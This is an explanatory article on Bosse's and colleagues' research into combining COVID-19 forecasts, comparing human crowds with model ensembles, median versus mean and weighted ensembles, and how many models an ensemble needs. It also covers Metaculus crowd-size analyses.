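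Combining the two groups' forecasts beat using either group's alone in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was deaths four weeks ahead on the natural scale, where the experts did better than the whole crowd. The whole crowd's advantage can't be attributed to diversity alone, because it also had more forecasts to combine. The expert label is weak evidence of skill, because people chose it themselves and it didn't require any knowledge of COVID-19 in the UK.

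Forecasting the reproduction number was meant to let people concentrate on how the epidemic would change while a model handled reporting delays and arithmetic. For cases, this method did about as well as direct forecasting on the log scale. For deaths, it did about twice as badly as the ensemble two weeks ahead, and its 90% intervals contained only 6 of the 13 outcomes.

Much of the problem probably came from converting cases to deaths. Participants could preview the cases that their forecast implied, but not the deaths. The model estimated the share of reported cases that would end in death from the previous four weeks and held it constant. That share was changing quickly as vaccination progressed, the Delta variant spread and infections shifted towards younger people. The forecasts predicted too many deaths until the end of July and too few in August, and participants had no way to correct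 this. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people can predict a reproduction number.

Adding these poor forecasts to the direct forecasts slightly improved the crowd's score for deaths two weeks ahead on the log scale, from 0.99 to 0.97. On the natural scale, adding them clearly worsened the score, from 0.89 to 1.06.

### The earlier study in Germany and Poland

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, had already tried this with a smaller crowd. They collected forecasts for 21 weeks from October 2020, before the European Hub started, and submitted them to the German and Polish hub. There were 32 participants, but a typical forecast combined predictions from only six of them. Unlike the UK study, this one compared the crowd with an ensemble that excluded it, which the researchers rebuilt from the other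 teams' forecasts, using five models on average.

| WIS relative to the ensemble (natural scale) | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, cases | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Crowd, deaths | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

At every horizon, the human crowd did better than the ensemble on cases and worse on deaths. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. The human forecasters may have known about the new partial lockdown and the stricter testing criteria, which a model fitted to past counts would not take into account. Models have an advantage on deaths because they can calculate how today's cases lead to deaths after a delay. The crowd did better on cases even though it was severely overconfident. Four weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained only 5% of the outcomes.

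The UK results don't support the idea that people are better at forecasting cases and models are better at forecasting deaths. On the natural scale, the only one the earlier study used, the UK's direct forecasts did slightly worse than the ensemble on cases but better on deaths two weeks ahead. Bosse warns in the thesis that such a neat explanation could easily be based on noise, given how few people and weeks the studies covered.

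The German and Polish study also tested whether adding a less accurate forecast can improve an ensemble. Bosse and colleagues added three forecasts one at a time, one from the crowd and two from simple epidemiological models. The renewal model extrapolated the recent reproduction number, and the convolution model predicted deaths from earlier cases. The convolution model was worse than the ensemble at every horizon, by 80% at four weeks, but adding it lowered the ensemble's WIS for deaths by 6% to 9%.

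This can happen because a median moves only part of the way towards a new forecast. Suppose five models predict 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 deaths, and 96 people die. The median is 100, an error of 4. Adding a sixth model that predicts 40, a much worse forecast than any of the others, lowers the median to 95 and reduces the error to 1. The new forecast is far too low, but it moves the median in the right direction and only by a small amount. The mean would have fallen from 100 to 90, increasing the error from 4 to 6.

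In the thesis abstract, Bosse describes adding forecasts as "generally advantageous", even when they were worse than the existing ensemble, but the detailed results are more mixed. Across the three forecasts, both outcomes and all horizons, there were 20 additions to the median ensemble, and 13 improved it. In 15 of the 20 additions, the added forecast was worse than the ensemble, and only 8 of those 15 improved it. Four of the 8 came from the convolution model. Adding the renewal model made the ensemble worse for both cases and deaths at three and four weeks.

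## How should forecasts be combined, and how many are enough?

For the Hub's forecasts, the unweighted median of all available models did about as well as any more elaborate method researchers tried, and combining about four models gave most of the benefit. Giving more weight to models with good records, or using only those models, did not reliably help. Bosse co-authored three of the studies behind these conclusions and, while working at Metaculus, also found that a large crowd usually beat a small group of its best members.

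### Why the Hub switched from the mean to the median

The Hub combined forecasts one quantile at a time. To get the ensemble's 90% quantile for deaths in Poland two weeks ahead, it averaged every model's 90% quantile for that target, and it did the same at the other 22 levels. Until 26 July 2021 it used the arithmetic mean, so one bad forecast could make the ensemble much worse.

Suppose five models' 97.5% quantiles for weekly deaths are 200, 220, 240, 260 and 5,000. The mean is 1,184, far above the plausible range of four of the five forecasts. The median is 240, and would still be 240 if the highest quantile were 50,000. Counts can't fall below zero, so errors like this mostly stretch the upper end of a mean ensemble's intervals. The Hub's organisers switched to the median for this reason.

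The American hub had made the same change a year earlier. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, trace such outliers to software errors, wrong assumptions and faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths, and some models' forecasts went badly wrong. A week later, the data providers had moved those deaths to earlier dates.

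A drawback of the median is that it gives little weight to outliers, which are sometimes right. At the start of a wave, for example, only one or two models may predict the coming growth.

Combining quantiles can also hide disagreement between models, even with the median. If one model's 90% interval is 90–110 and another's is 190–210, averaging the endpoints gives 140–160, which is as narrow as the original intervals even though they don't overlap. The alternative is to treat each model as equally likely to be right, which gives an interval of roughly 90–210. Ray and colleagues point out that this method would reflect disagreement better but would again be vulnerable to extreme forecasts.

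Sherratt and colleagues rebuilt the European ensemble in four ways and divided each version's score by the baseline's.

| Outcome and horizon | Unweighted mean | Unweighted median | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
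| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The unweighted mean was slightly better than the unweighted median for forecasting cases one week ahead, and the two tied at two weeks. The median was better in every other comparison, by a wide margin for deaths.

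The 1.81 for deaths one week ahead is, like the other figures, an average of ratios, so a few very high ratios could have produced it even if the mean usually did better than the baseline. If 31 countries had a ratio of 0.6 and one had a ratio of 39, the average would be 1.8. Ray and colleagues also tested both methods on European forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, and the mean's average WIS for deaths was about 666 higher than the median's. That difference is far more than the Hub ensemble's typical WIS of about 15 for a one-week-ahead forecast of 100 deaths. In the American data, the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly.

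### Weighting models by their record

Sherratt and colleagues used inverse-score weighting, which makes each model's weight proportional to 1/*S*, where *S* is its relative WIS, and scales the weights to add up to 1. Three models with relative scores of 0.5, 1 and 2 would get 57%, 29% and 14%. The Hub's models usually differed less than this. The middle half of their scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.36, and a model at the better end (0.82) would get about 1.7 times the weight of one at the worse end.

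Weighting greatly improved the mean for deaths at the first three horizons, probably because it reduced the influence of models that sometimes made wild forecasts. If the model that predicted 5,000 had a relative WIS ten times that of each of the other four, its weight would drop from 20% to 2.4%, and the mean would fall from 1,184 to 346. The median already limits the influence of such forecasts without weights. In the table, weighting never improved the median and made it slightly worse in five of the eight rows.

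The weights may not be the only reason for that. Sherratt and colleagues calculated the weighted median with the Harrell–Davis estimator, which gives every value some influence but the middle values the most. Even with equal weights, the standard version of this estimator would give 513 rather than 240 in the example. The weighted median may therefore have been less robust to outliers than the ordinary one.

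Ray and colleagues tested a more flexible method on American forecasts. Bosse is one of the paper's 15 authors, most of them in alphabetical order. The method gives each model a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS)

and chooses θ afresh each week as the value that would have produced the best ensemble over the previous 12 weeks. At θ = 0, all models count equally. At θ = 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of a model with 1.2, whereas inverse-score weighting would give it only 1.5 times the weight. The researchers applied this to the ten best recent models.

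Weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths in the data used to develop the method, from July 2020 to April 2021. In a later test with the settings fixed, on forecasts made from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022, weighting still helped for deaths, but for cases the weighted median's average WIS was about 2,400 higher than the unweighted median's.

Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how steadily the individual models performed. A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, and the method identified them, but the best model for cases often changed within weeks. In July 2021, the Karlen-pypm model was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by far. The ensemble therefore gave it more weight, just before it became the worst model by predicting continued growth past the peak. Much the same happened with another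 model during the Omicron wave.

The American hub began weighting models in its death forecasts in November 2021. Two months later, it capped any one model's weight at 30%, because a retrospective analysis showed that a cap of 20% or 30% would have considerably improved weighted forecasts of cases.

In Europe, the same weighting method did worse than the unweighted median for both outcomes. However, Ray and colleagues had chosen the same ten top models for the whole continent, and roughly half of the European models covered only a few countries. The weighted ensemble therefore contained only a few models in many countries, and its poor results may have come from its small size as much as from the weights.

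### What happens as an ensemble grows

Friederike Becker of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and three colleagues avoided this problem in their November 2026 study by treating each country and outcome separately. Bosse is the third author. The study covers 52 weekly forecast dates from March 2021 to March 2022 in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the UK and France, the five countries with the most models.

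For each country and outcome, the researchers built every possible ensemble, of every size, from the models that had forecast for at least half of the period. Ten models, for example, can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four. The researchers kept only the ensembles with forecasts from every member on at least half of the dates, and combined the forecasts in each with an unweighted median. They then compared each ensemble's WIS with that of an ensemble of all available models, focusing on forecasts one and two weeks ahead.

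Larger ensembles generally did better, and in most countries the biggest improvement came from going from two models to four. After that, accuracy levelled off or improved slowly, although forecasts of deaths in Poland kept improving moderately. With few exceptions, ensembles of at least four models beat the baseline. Becker and colleagues note that earlier work on American forecasts also found diminishing returns beyond four models.

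A simplified calculation shows why the gains shrink. Suppose all models are unbiased, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of *k* forecasts then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

Adding models reduces only the second term, because averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. Averaging four models removes three-quarters of what averaging can remove, and averaging eight removes seven-eighths. The formula is for a mean, but Becker and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the analysis with means.

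Performance also varied less between large ensembles than between small ones, so the choice of models mattered less as ensembles grew. This is partly inevitable because large ensembles drawn from the same pool share most of their models. But the variation already shrank with size among small ensembles, some of which had no models in common.

### Choosing the best or most varied models

Some small ensembles beat the full one, but an organiser would have to identify them in advance to benefit. Becker and colleagues simulated trying to do this. At each date, they selected the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, using only outcomes known at the time. They combined these models by mean or median, with equal or inverse-score weights.

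Ensembles of selected models mostly performed about as well as the full ensemble. Selection improved forecasts in some countries and worsened them in others. For deaths, it worsened them more often than it improved them, and the largest declines in performance were also for deaths. Weighting the selected models worked slightly better than treating them equally. The clearest improvement was for cases in Poland with a weighted median, but the researchers found nothing distinctive about the models chosen there and think the improvement may be due to chance. That is plausible, since they tried up to 16 versions of the method for each country and outcome. Selection did somewhat worse in countries with fewer models.

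They also tested whether variety helps. In theory it should, as a standard formula for squared errors shows:

squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from the mean forecast

If two models predict 80 and 120 and the outcome is 110, their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. Each model is 20 away from the mean forecast of 100, so the second term is 400. The combined forecast's squared error is 500 − 400 = 100. For a given level of individual accuracy, more disagreement makes the combination better, but disagreement that only reflects larger individual errors doesn't help.

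Becker and colleagues sorted models into three types, which were mechanistic (representing how infection spreads), statistical (extrapolating from data) and semi-mechanistic (mixing the two). Ensembles of several types were not clearly better than ensembles of a single type, but this is weak evidence because few single-type ensembles were available. They also found no clear relationship between an ensemble's accuracy and how far apart its members' predictions were.

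Choosing one type of model over another doesn't seem promising either. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* covers two years of forecasts scored on the log scale. The types appeared to differ in accuracy, but little systematic difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each target was to predict. Models built for a single country did slightly better than models covering several, but the evidence for this was weak, and much of the variation between models remained unexplained. The preprint is by Sherratt, Grah and five colleagues, who do not include Bosse.

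### The forecast combination puzzle and the advice to organisers

Economists have long known that simple averages of forecasts tend to match or beat weighted ones, even though the best possible weights should in theory do better. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that the best weights have to be estimated from limited data, which makes the estimates noisy.

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combination a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is 4% higher. If noisy data lead the organiser to use 80% and 20%, the variance rises to 0.70, which is 12% higher than with equal weights. Overestimating the difference in accuracy here increases the variance more than ignoring it does. The relative accuracy of the Hub's models also changed over time, so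 last month's best weights, even if estimated perfectly, could be wrong this month.

Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect around four to six models and combine them with an unweighted median. This number makes most sense as a recruitment target, because their results give no reason for an organiser who already has 15 models to discard nine, and a larger pool also protects against teams dropping out. If two of five forecasts are extreme in the same direction, the median is still one of the other three, whereas with only three forecasts it would be one of the extreme ones.

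The advice is based on one disease, one year, the five countries where participation was highest, and whichever models volunteers chose to submit. The pool contained no near-identical or clearly bad models, so the study can't show that organisers should include those too. If three models in a group of five were identical, the median would always equal their forecast. Becker and colleagues also leave open whether more sophisticated weighting, such as directly optimising the weights, could do better.

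An ensemble may not beat the best individual model by much. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) report that the US COVID-19 ensemble outperformed the best single model by only 1%, and that US influenza ensembles have often ranked below individual models. To do as well with a single model, however, organisers would have to identify the best one beforehand, and neither Ray and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues found a dependable way to do this for cases.

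### Bosse's analyses of Metaculus

On Metaculus, members of the public give probabilities for future events. Metaculus combines these forecasts into its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Bosse analysed the platform's yes-or-no questions in two essays. Both use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

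In *More Is Probably More* (2023), Bosse examined how accuracy depends on the number of forecasters. He simulated crowds of different sizes on the same question, drawing 5,000 random samples at each size and averaging their scores. Comparing questions with large crowds to questions with small ones would be misleading, because popular questions may be easier. The analysis used questions with at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lifetime.

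Larger crowds did better on average. Each doubling in size brought a roughly similar percentage improvement, though the gains probably diminished. Scores also varied less from sample to sample as crowds grew, but this variation hardly changed beyond about 30 people. Bosse warned that the method probably overstates the benefit of size, because a larger sample is more likely to include recent forecasts, made when more was known.

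The other analysis compared the best forecasters with everyone else. For each question, Bosse ranked participants by their reputation score, a measure of past participation and performance, and combined the forecasts of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. Only 175 questions had at least 200 forecasters, while 1,033 had at least 50.

The top group almost always did worse than the full crowd. The top five also did worse than the crowd without them, but the top 30 beat the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Removing the best forecasters always made the crowd's forecasts worse. Surprisingly, removing those with the lowest reputations also made them slightly worse. New members start with a low reputation, so this may have removed newcomers more than bad forecasters.

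Past performance was still useful on Metaculus. The platform's own algorithm, which gives better forecasters more weight without discarding the others, beat the Community Prediction in most comparisons. The algorithm also pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1, and Bosse could not tell how much of the advantage came from this and how much from the weighting.

These results resemble those of Becker and colleagues, but yes-or-no questions differ from epidemic forecasts in ways that affect how best to combine them. A probability can't exceed 100%, so no participant can distort an average as badly as a model that predicts 5,000 deaths instead of 240. Teams also submitted new forecasts to the Hub on the same day each week, whereas a Metaculus forecast can be months old. A large crowd is more likely to include someone who has just updated their forecast in response to news, so some of its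 advantage over the top five may come from fresher forecasts.
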